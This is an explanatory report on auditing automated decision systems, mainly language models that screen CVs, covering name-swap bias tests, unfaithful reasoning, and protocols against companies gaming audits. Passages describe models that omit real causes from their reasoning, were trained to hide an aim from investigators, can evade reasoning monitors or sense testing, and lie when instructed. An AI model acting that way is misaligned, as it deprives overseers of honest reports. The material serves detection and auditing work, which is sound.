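*Null Compliance* argues that the law still has some value, and that it is most likely to bring change by making employers measure outcomes, discuss what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. That is weak evidence that employers are making a habit of such reviews, and it does not show that applicants there fared better, since the recruiters who replaced the tool may be biased too. Of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024.

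The case for records is stronger, because without the published audits nobody could have discovered the pooled results, the random scores or the missing data. But some employers replaced their old audit with a new one at the same web address, and the old one would have been lost if researchers had not saved copies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive run by the enforcing agency, and *Null Compliance* proposes that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the score. With both changes, a missing audit would be evidence of a violation.

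Some state lawmakers have turned to liability instead. Since 1 October 2026, a Connecticut law has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes bills in the New York State legislature that would extend the city's approach to tools that are not the main factor in a decision. The bills would also let applicants sue the companies that develop and sell these tools, so someone in Mobley's position would no longer have to argue that the supplier was the employer's agent.

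## Language models that screen job applicants: stated reasons and actual causes

Employers can use a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read CVs and recommend whom to interview. Unlike COMPAS or Rotterdam's 500 decision trees, the model can also write out its reasoning, but that reasoning may leave out what affected the recommendation. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed the names on otherwise identical CVs and found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, although the written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

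### How a language model rates a CV

Developers train a language model on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and then train it further to follow instructions. An employer who uses one for hiring needs no labels or past decisions. Staff write a prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language, and software adds the job details and one CV. In their experiments, Karvonen and Marks prompted the model to act as a candidate screening agent and answer "yes" or "no", either at once or after brief reasoning.

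An employer can tell the model in its prompt to accept only candidates in the top 10%, without setting a numerical threshold. But a model that reads one CV at a time can't compare applicants, so the employer can't know in advance how many people the model will accept. When Karvonen and Marks gave this instruction to Claude 4 Sonnet, it rejected nearly everyone.

### Changing only the name

Economists developed paired testing to study human recruiters. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. The method suits language models even better, because a tester can submit both versions of a CV to the same model without arousing suspicion.

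Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such a test on 14 models, using about 6,000 real job advertisements. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer reveal no difference, so the result depends on the rest. With GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, only the candidate with the White name got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black name in 443. The gap in callback rates is

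(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

If the name made no difference, the split among these 1,396 pairs should be close to even. McNemar's test measures how far it is from even:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about once in 20 such tests, so 186 rules it out for practical purposes.

Like the journalists' second test in Rotterdam, this test identifies a cause. It also doesn't require knowing any real applicant's race, information that was often missing from New York's audits. But a name can suggest education, income or citizenship as well as race, so strictly speaking the test measures the effect of the name rather than race.

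### What realistic details changed

Earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove the gaps. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this in tests with similarly little context. They then added information that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. They kept the instructions against bias, using four versions and averaging the results.

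With details about Meta, one open model, Mistral Small 24B, went from a gap of 2 points to one of 11 points in favour of Black candidates. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash also changed:

| What the prompt contained | Form of the answer | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| No company details | Yes or no | Close to zero |
| Details about Meta | Yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
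| Details about Meta | Reasoning first | None measurable |
| Details about Meta, top 10% only | Reasoning first | The gap returned |

An employer who tested only the first or third set-up would have concluded that the software was even-handed.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but removing them left the gap about the same. Removing names may not help either. In another test, they replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

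These experiments are still simpler than real hiring. Most included no detailed job description, and they covered only Black and White men and women. An employer therefore can't use the percentages to predict how large the gap would be in its own system.

### Newer models and opposite results

Gao and colleagues found that none of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that significantly favoured men, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no measurable gap in either test.

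Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old bias and then brought models closer to neutrality. The evidence for the first step is thin because it rests on only one model from 2023. The clean result for GPT-5.4-mini also comes from the kind of bare prompt that hid the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's study. The model answered in one word, with its reasoning switched off.

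The direction of a model's gender bias can depend on what it is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 CVs. They made male and female versions of every CV and had each model answer in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

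But the men's and women's CVs differed in descriptive words as well as in name, title and pronouns. The women's contained words such as "understanding", and the men's contained words such as "technical". Keita and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 300 CVs with identical wording. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the original gap, and the descriptive words explained the rest.

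A model can favour women in one decision and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested rated women as more qualified and more hirable, but recommended lower pay for them. An employer who checked only interview decisions would miss the bias in pay.

The wording of the job advertisement can also affect which applicants a model favours. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language led some open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. A supplier's test on one set of advertisements may therefore be a poor guide to another customer's results.

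Telling a model to ignore gender often fails to remove bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women in a test with Japanese CVs, even when they were instructed to disregard name and gender. The name was the main sign of gender, so hiding it should help more than such an instruction, as long as the rest of the CV does not reveal gender.

### Causes missing from the reasoning

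Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review it. In the conditions with significant gaps, they found no reasoning that mentioned either. They then looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and none of the reasoning acknowledged this.

Any small edit to a text can tip a close decision, so some of those 63 changes may have had little to do with race or gender as such. But reasoning that cites only experience or skills omits what the testers edited, so it is not a faithful explanation.

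A tester can check whether a model's stated reasons omit a cause only after thinking of that cause. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps. One language model reads a few of the CVs and proposes features that might influence decisions. Another program writes two versions of each CV, one with the feature and one without. The model under test judges both versions, and the software compares the decisions using McNemar's test, with a stricter significance threshold because it tests many features at once. A language model then checks whether the reasoning cites the feature in pairs that received different decisions. The software reports the feature only if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of those pairs.

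Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 pairings of a CV and a job description. Five models favoured women and five favoured Black candidates, without mentioning gender or race in their stated reasons. The effects were mostly between 3 and 5 points. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers, although the job description included no language requirement.

A language model can give plausible reasons for opposite decisions on nearly identical applications. Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of a loan application that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. An applicant who saw only the explanation for her own decision would have no reason to doubt it.

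Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of ordinary cases, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Mentioning race does not make a decision fair. In university admissions, Grok's reasoning sometimes counted an applicant's background as an advantage. In loan decisions, it mentioned the background but called it irrelevant, and a tester would still have to check that claim by changing the background and seeing whether the decision changed.

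The method can miss features that the first model never proposes. The hiring tests also covered only software engineering jobs, so they do not show whether the same models would favour women applying to be nurses or chief executives.

### Planting a hint

With real CVs, researchers first have to discover what influences a decision. They can avoid this difficulty by planting the influence themselves:

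1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
2. They ask again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor believes it is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed by a hint for which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

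The type of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model itself had chosen this answer earlier | 35.5% |
| An expert believed it | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained it without permission | 79.4% |

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier result for a model of the same name, but these figures do not prove that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, the standard for what counted as acknowledging them was broader, and the supplier may have updated the model. Classifying the same cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

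People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword check, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A rejected applicant would probably receive something like the final answer, so an auditor needs to see the reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including the more recent DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The hints concerned a person's preferences, such as political views. Some prompts stated the preference outright, while others included emails or browsing history from which the model had to infer it. The hint came either in the user's message or from a tool, such as a file lookup.

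They measured how often an answer followed the preference without the reasoning recording a decision to do so:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records it)

If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference, and the reasoning for 20 of those 50 includes the decision to follow it, the result is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. In all 15 models, this decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the preference was implicit, and less often when it came through a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make the decision appear more often. Both conditions would apply to a recruiting assistant that searched a manager's old emails and inferred whom she liked to hire.

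Some of a model's computation may never appear in its written reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports tests in which models received meaningless filler text in place of written reasoning. On one task, this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 61.7% to 91.7%, though technical limits on the test may have affected that figure. In September 2026 OpenAI warned that its GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their reasoning. It based this warning mainly on tests that instructed the models to do so. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

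A model's written reasoning can still help an auditor, because any mention of an applicant's race is worth investigating. But if the reasoning doesn't mention race, the auditor has learned little about whether race mattered, and has to change the CV and run the model again.

### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct the bias inside the model. As a language model processes a CV, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. They averaged these numbers separately for texts about Black people and texts about White people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, roughly a scale on which the model represents race. They did the same for gender.

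They then moved every text to the midpoint of each scale. For one scale, if **v** is a list of numbers, **u** the direction (with length 1), ⟨**v**, **u**⟩ the position of **v** along it and b the midpoint between the two averages, the edited list is

**v**′ = **v** − (⟨**v**, **u**⟩ − b)**u**

Suppose texts about Black people average 1 on the scale and texts about White people average 5, so the midpoint is 3. If a CV is at 4.6, the edit subtracts 1.6 to move it to 3 and leaves everything unrelated to the scale unchanged. A version of the CV with a different name, at 1.3, also moves to 3. The rest of the model can no longer use this scale to tell the two versions apart.

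In the four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. Karvonen and Marks had derived the directions from short artificial texts, but the edit also worked on real CVs, including those where only the applicant's college suggested their race. Acceptance rates in the unbiased tests changed by at most 1.8 points. The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

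This edit requires the model file, so an employer who rents a commercial model over the internet cannot make it. The edit also corrects bias only for traits for which someone has found a direction, and Karvonen and Marks did not look for directions for age or disability.

Access to a model's internal workings does not help with every task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluated explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the input and checking the result. Tools for reading a model's internal numbers gave no benefit, either in the first evaluation or in a repeat on the model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on.

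### Searching for a hidden aim

If a model favours one group, a regulator may want to know whether its designer intended this. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and other researchers tested whether investigators could find an aim deliberately trained into a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how this "auditing game" worked. One team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The team also trained the model not to reveal this aim. Other teams, who did not know the aim, then had to find it.

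Several teams found it, but one did not. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, attribute the difference to access:

| Access | Result |
|---|---|
| Model file and training data | Found the hidden aim |
| Questions and answers only | Did not find it |

The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data. Because they also had the model file, the game does not show whether the file alone would have been enough. Only one team worked from outside, so its failure may be partly due to a lack of skill or to bad luck.

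A larger experiment makes outside testing look more promising. *AuditBench* (2026) describes 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which AI agents investigated in place of humans. The agents did best overall with tools that organised their questioning of the model and relied only on its answers. Tools that examine a model's internal workings helped in some cases, but their raw output was too long and noisy for the agents to use without filtering.

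Arcuschin and colleagues obtained a similar result with planted bias. They wrote secret preferences into a model's instructions and told it not to mention them in its reasoning. Their outside test found 34 of the 40 preferences and correctly identified the direction of each one it found.

Finding an aim in a model does not show that its designer intended it. In the auditing game, the organisers had planted the aim, but elsewhere the same behaviour could be an accident of training. Nobody has shown, for example, that developers meant their models to prefer women's CVs. They may have overcorrected while trying to remove an older bias.

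Training data can provide better evidence of intent because somebody selected it. If a developer had written thousands of examples in which the better-qualified older applicant lost, it would be hard to believe that was an accident. But an employer can also put a preference in the prompt and delete it before an audit. An investigator with only the model file and training data would find nothing wrong, so the employer's saved prompts matter as well. This kind of search would also miss the choice of a biased target, as in the hospital case.

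### Asking fewer questions

Testing a model from the outside can take many questions. Gao and colleagues needed 48,048 answers from each model for race alone, and only 5.8% of the GPT-3.5 pairs had different answers. Companies may charge for each question or limit how many an auditor can ask, and the auditor has to repeat the tests when the model changes.

In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of questions needed by choosing each set in light of the earlier answers. They measure whether a model ranks people equally well in two groups, rather than changing names in pairs. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini read short biographies and gave its confidence that each person had a certain occupation, such as nurse. For each gender, the auditor compares a random nurse with a random person who is not a nurse, using the same pairwise accuracy measure as for COMPAS.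 If the nurse gets the higher confidence 95% of the time among women and 92% among men, the gap is 0.03.

The method starts with a small, balanced set of questions. The auditor then trains two small models on the answers. Both must closely reproduce every answer so far, but one makes the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. If they give gaps of 0.10 and 0.02, the true gap probably lies between them. The auditor next asks the questions on which the two models disagree most, because those answers will rule out more of the remaining possibilities. The auditor repeats this process until the range is narrow enough.

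The table compares the average number of questions this took with the number for a random sample balanced across groups.

| System tested | Permitted error | Chosen questions | Balanced random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector with planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech detector with planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini on biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini on biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

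The method reduced the number of questions needed the most, by a factor of 41, on a system that Hartmann and colleagues had themselves made severely biased. With the commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, the factor was about five at the stricter level, and the method did worse than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 questions. The true gaps in that model were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate that may be off by 0.02 could miss the smallest of them.

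The auditor must know the right answer for every biography and the group its subject belongs to, and such data are rarely available in hiring. Training the small models repeatedly also takes a lot of computing power, which may offset some of the savings for a newspaper or a charity. When the small models are built very differently from the system being tested, the range they give is only a rough guide.

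Several organisations can also audit the same model together, each testing it on its own private cases, as *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes. For each group of people, they share only the number of cases they tested and the number that got a positive decision. Adding up these counts gives the same selection rates as one large audit, without anyone sharing a CV.

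A dishonest auditor can ruin the result by inventing counts. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make a gap of 23 points look acceptable. Biswas and colleagues therefore divide the audit into rounds with a fixed number of questions, and give less weight to any auditor whose new counts are inconsistent with its earlier ones. This reduced the error by up to 78% on average. Audits of nearly fair models remain the hardest to protect, because a small distortion is enough to change the verdict.

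## Meta's advertisement library: audits that the audited company can see coming

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a searchable library of the advertisements that run on them. In 2024 Japanese regulators searched it to see how many scams the company was letting through. Meta worked out what they were likely to search for and removed the scam advertisements that those searches would find. The searches then returned far fewer scams, but this was little evidence of how many remained on the rest of the platform. Researchers who test a hiring model with altered CVs run a similar risk, because they assume that the model gives them the same results it would give an employer.

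Reuters revealed the clean-up after reviewing internal documents from several Meta departments. Carrier Management (2025) republished the story on 31 December 2025, and Interaksyon reprinted it a week later as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

### A test the company could prepare for

Meta screens advertisements automatically. According to *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, the system blocks an advertisement only if it rates the likelihood of fraud at 95% or higher. If it accurately rated 100 advertisements as each 90% likely to be fraudulent, it would let all 100 run, including about 90 scams.

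Meta opened its advertisement library in 2018 as a transparency tool. Anyone can search it for phrases such as "guaranteed profit". Japanese regulators searched it during a flood of investment scams and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI, and one Meta document described their searches as a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion and could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%.

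The company stepped up its enforcement against scams in Japan. Its staff also identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams in the library, searched for them repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. In the documents, they said they aimed to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. A legislator from the governing party said in an interview that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

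### Meta's answer

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scams from the library was not misleading, because the company also removes them from its platforms. He argued that fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platforms. He denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation, and said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Stone has a point, since a deleted scam can no longer cheat anyone. But the searches stopped being a fair sample. Suppose 10,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulators' usual searches find 1,000. If the company deletes only those 1,000, the number of scams falls by 10%, but the regulators see a fall of 100%. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater". Reuters did not report how many scams remained outside the searches, so it is unknown how much the situation in Japan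 really improved.

### Evidence from outside the library

Regulators can also use evidence that the company does not control. Taiwan built its own AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platform, and set up a website where citizens can report fraud. It also forced the large platforms to verify all advertisers. Its digital ministry told Reuters that the rate of investment scams in advertisements had fallen by 96% over the past year. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29% in the places that required it. The ministry's figure covers a longer period and several measures, so the two are not directly comparable. Meta also found that its software showed the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead, so a fall in one country may overstate the fall worldwide.

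Police records, which count victims rather than advertisements, show 9,523 cases of investment fraud through social media in 2025, 48.5% more than in 2024, according to 日本時事新聞's *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務省が大手5社から聞き取り* (2026), a Japanese news report. This kind of fraud therefore kept growing after the library searches had come back clean. The figures don't show that Meta's advertisements got worse, because the cases involve many platforms and many began with a private message. The monthly figure has since fallen, from 1,169 in September 2025 to 483 in September 2026.

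The Japanese government has asked Meta and four other companies to report by 16 March 2027 how many advertisements they refused because of failed identity checks, what share of removal requests they met, and how long they took. A government review in July 2026 had found that four of the five, including Meta, had not disclosed enough about removals. The companies will again supply the figures.

On 3 December 2026 the European Union announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by failing to protect users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists public evidence, Meta's replies to the Commission's questions, and complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators among its sources. It says that millions of scam advertisements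 generated billions of views in the EU. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million advertisements in the past year, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The number of removals does not show how many scams remain. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

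### When the auditor gets different answers

Any audit that queries a system measures the answers the auditor gets, which may differ from those the public gets. Godinot and colleagues, who cite the library case, point out that regulators usually announce their audits or run ones that companies can easily recognise. The difference in answers may not be deliberate. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice while researchers were studying its effect on polarisation in 2020. Language models can also often detect that someone is testing them, according to research that Goyal and colleagues cite.

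Changing a few answers can reverse the result of a small audit. Suppose a lender's approval rates for men and women may differ by at most 5 percentage points. An auditor submits applications from 200 men and 200 women. The lender's system approves 60 men (30%) and 48 women (24%), so the gap is 6 points and the lender should fail. If the lender changes two of its 400 answers to the auditor, so that 50 women (25%) appear to be approved, the gap is 5 points and the lender passes.

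Godinot and colleagues prove that the number of changed answers, m, must be at least

m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n<sub>min</sub>,

where d is the true gap in the sample, ε the permitted gap, and n<sub>min</sub> the number of people in the smaller group. In the example, (0.06 − 0.05) × 200 = 2. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, a single changed answer would move their approval rate by 2.5 points. Auditors should therefore include enough people from every group.

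With 200 people in each group, the gap has a margin of error of almost 9 points, so an audit of this size could not reliably detect a one-point excess even if the company answered every question honestly. Asking 40,000 questions would cut the margin of error to about 0.9 points, and the company would have to change 200 answers to hide one point.

### Questions with known answers

An auditor can catch changed answers by including some questions whose public answers it already knows. For instance, it could submit a few applications through the lender's ordinary website, then submit them again during the audit. If the lender answers one of them differently the second time, the auditor has grounds to investigate.

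The chance of catching at least one changed answer is

P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)<sup>k</sup>

Here n is the number of questions in the audit, m is the number of changed answers, k is the number of known answers, and q is the chance that the company cannot tell a known-answer question from the others. If it can never tell them apart, q is 1. Each known answer then has an m/n chance of being changed, and the manipulation goes unnoticed only if none of the k known answers is changed.

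If the company changes 20 of its 400 answers, each answer the auditor already knows has a 5% chance of exposing the company. With ten known answers, the probability that none exposes it is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so the auditor catches the company about 40% of the time. If the company changes only two answers, the auditor catches it about 5% of the time.

| Known answers | Chance of catching 2 changed answers | Chance of catching 20 changed answers |
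|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 92.3% |

In a balanced audit of 400 questions, a company must change 20 answers to hide a ten-point excess. An auditor who already knew 50 of the answers would therefore probably catch a company that hid a large disparity, but not one that hid a very small one.

A mismatch does not prove cheating, because the company may have retrained its model since the auditor collected the public answers, and a language model may answer the same question differently by chance. Auditors can reduce this uncertainty by collecting the public answers close to the audit and asking each question more than once. Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could also get known answers from paid volunteers online. That would work less well, because volunteers can give the right answer but not the answer the company's system would give, so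 an honest but inaccurate system would look dishonest.

### Hiding which questions count

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that keeps the company from knowing which of its answers the auditor will use:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a long list of cases that represents the people the system decides about.
2. The company runs its system on the whole list and commits to the answers, so that it cannot change them later.
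3. The auditor draws a random sample from the list and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups and compares the retrieved answers with any it already knows.

The third step uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval. Suppose the company's list contains four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means approval, and the auditor wants the third. It sends the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0, encrypted so that the company cannot tell a 0 from a 1. The company multiplies each number by the answer in the same position and adds up the results:

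0 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1

The encryption lets the company compute this sum without decrypting anything. The result is also encrypted, so only the auditor can read it. The company uses every entry on its list but does not learn which one the auditor requested. The auditor learns only the answers in its sample, so the company discloses no more than in an ordinary audit.

Retrieving each answer took about a millisecond from a file with room for about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from one about 65,000 times larger. The company does not have to alter its model. But the protocol does not prove that the answers came from the model the public uses, so the auditor still needs known answers. Zero-knowledge proofs can tie answers to a committed model, but they usually require more computation.

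### What the protocol guarantees

To hide something, the company now has to change answers across the whole list. If the list has 2,000 cases, divided equally between men and women, reducing the gap from 6 points to 5 takes ten changes, compared with two in a list of 400. The larger number of changes does not by itself make cheating easier to detect. The company changes 0.5% of the answers in both cases, so a known answer is no more likely to be one of those changed.

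The advantage comes from the random sample. If the gap on the whole list is exactly at the limit, the gap in the sample will be above it about half the time. A company that wants to be confident of passing must therefore reduce the gap further, and each additional change increases the risk of detection. According to the protocol's main theorem, a company can pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ by changing this many answers:

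m = (|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n<sub>min</sub>)) × N<sub>min</sub>

N<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group on the whole list, d is now the gap on that list, and the square root is the safety margin. Godinot and colleagues describe the formula's result as the number of answers a dishonest company must change. Their proof shows only that changing this many is enough, and changing fewer might be enough too. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the auditor any minimum chance of detection.

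They also calculated how well the protocol would work on models trained on real data about credit card defaults, reoffending and hate speech. In each case the company tries to hide half of its gap. The table gives the chance of catching the company with 50 known-answer questions, assuming it fails to recognise such a question 80% of the time.

| Data and groups compared | True gap | Ordinary audit | Hidden questions |
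|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 16.4 points | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Reoffending, by gender | 14.8 points | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 2.8 points | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the questions nearly doubled the chance of detection where that chance was low, but it would help less against a company that accepted a higher risk of failing. In all seven of the researchers' comparisons, including the four above, the safety margin was larger than the permitted gap, so no number of changes could make the company as confident of passing as the calculation required. The researchers assumed that the company would then remove the entire gap from the list, compared with half of it in an ordinary audit. Removing twice as much of the gap means changing twice the share of answers, which is why the chance of detection nearly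 doubled.

The protocol also requires a regulator with the power to impose it, and a list that resembles the people the system makes decisions about. The company knows the list, so it could still treat everyone on it differently from the public. Godinot and colleagues describe a stronger alternative in which the company runs its model on encrypted questions that it cannot read. This would remove the need for a shared list, but it takes much more computation and often requires changes to the model.

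A company may also change its model after passing an audit. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) proves that larger audits reduce the room for such changes but do not eliminate it. A regulator that wants to rely on a certificate therefore has to keep checking the system after certification.

### How much access, data and computing power?

Known answers and hidden questions both work from the outside. Goyal and colleagues investigated when an auditor also needs to see inside a model. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's work in three tasks, and varied what each probe had available:

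- **Access:** at the lowest level, the probe saw only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer, and then the model's internal layers, from the one nearest the output back towards the input.
- **Data:** the number of questions put to the model.
- **Computing power:** the size of the probe, measured by its number of parameters.

| Task | Models audited | Questions | Parameters in the probe | What mattered most |
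|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and computing power |
| Detect a manipulated answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detect a lie by a language model | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one internal layer |

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. With larger probes, asking more questions reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3. Because the task compares average outputs, the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. The main difficulty is collecting enough of them and having a probe that can use them.

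In the manipulation task, the company reported either the model's real response to a question or its response to a different one. Probes were judged by pairwise accuracy, as for COMPAS, which here is the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. With only the yes-or-no answer, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of questions. Adding the numerical score raised accuracy by 8 points on average, and adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 6. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 5, probably because it retains more information about the question. Asking more than about 100 questions per model helped little further, and larger probes rarely helped.

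The manipulation task shows that the fairness task relies on an assumption. Outputs are enough to measure a gap only if they are genuine, and an auditor can't tell that from a yes or no alone. An auditor with no inside access therefore needs other evidence, such as known answers. Inside access has a weakness too, because the company supplies the internal data. In the experiment, these data came from a real run of the model on another question. Goyal and colleagues expect that inventing convincing data for many layers would be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test this.

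### Detecting lies

The lie detection task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. They gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

Access to the layer nearest the output improved pairwise accuracy by 13 points on average, while each further layer added 1 point or less. More examples helped most when the probe could not see any layers:

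| Examples | No internal layers | One internal layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 73% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 98% |

Thirty times as many examples did not quite make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 examples, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 3.5 points. How much access helped also depended on the model. Probes that used only the text of the replies reached 91% on Gemma but only 78% on Mistral, so a rule based on tests of Gemma might give auditors of Mistral too little access.

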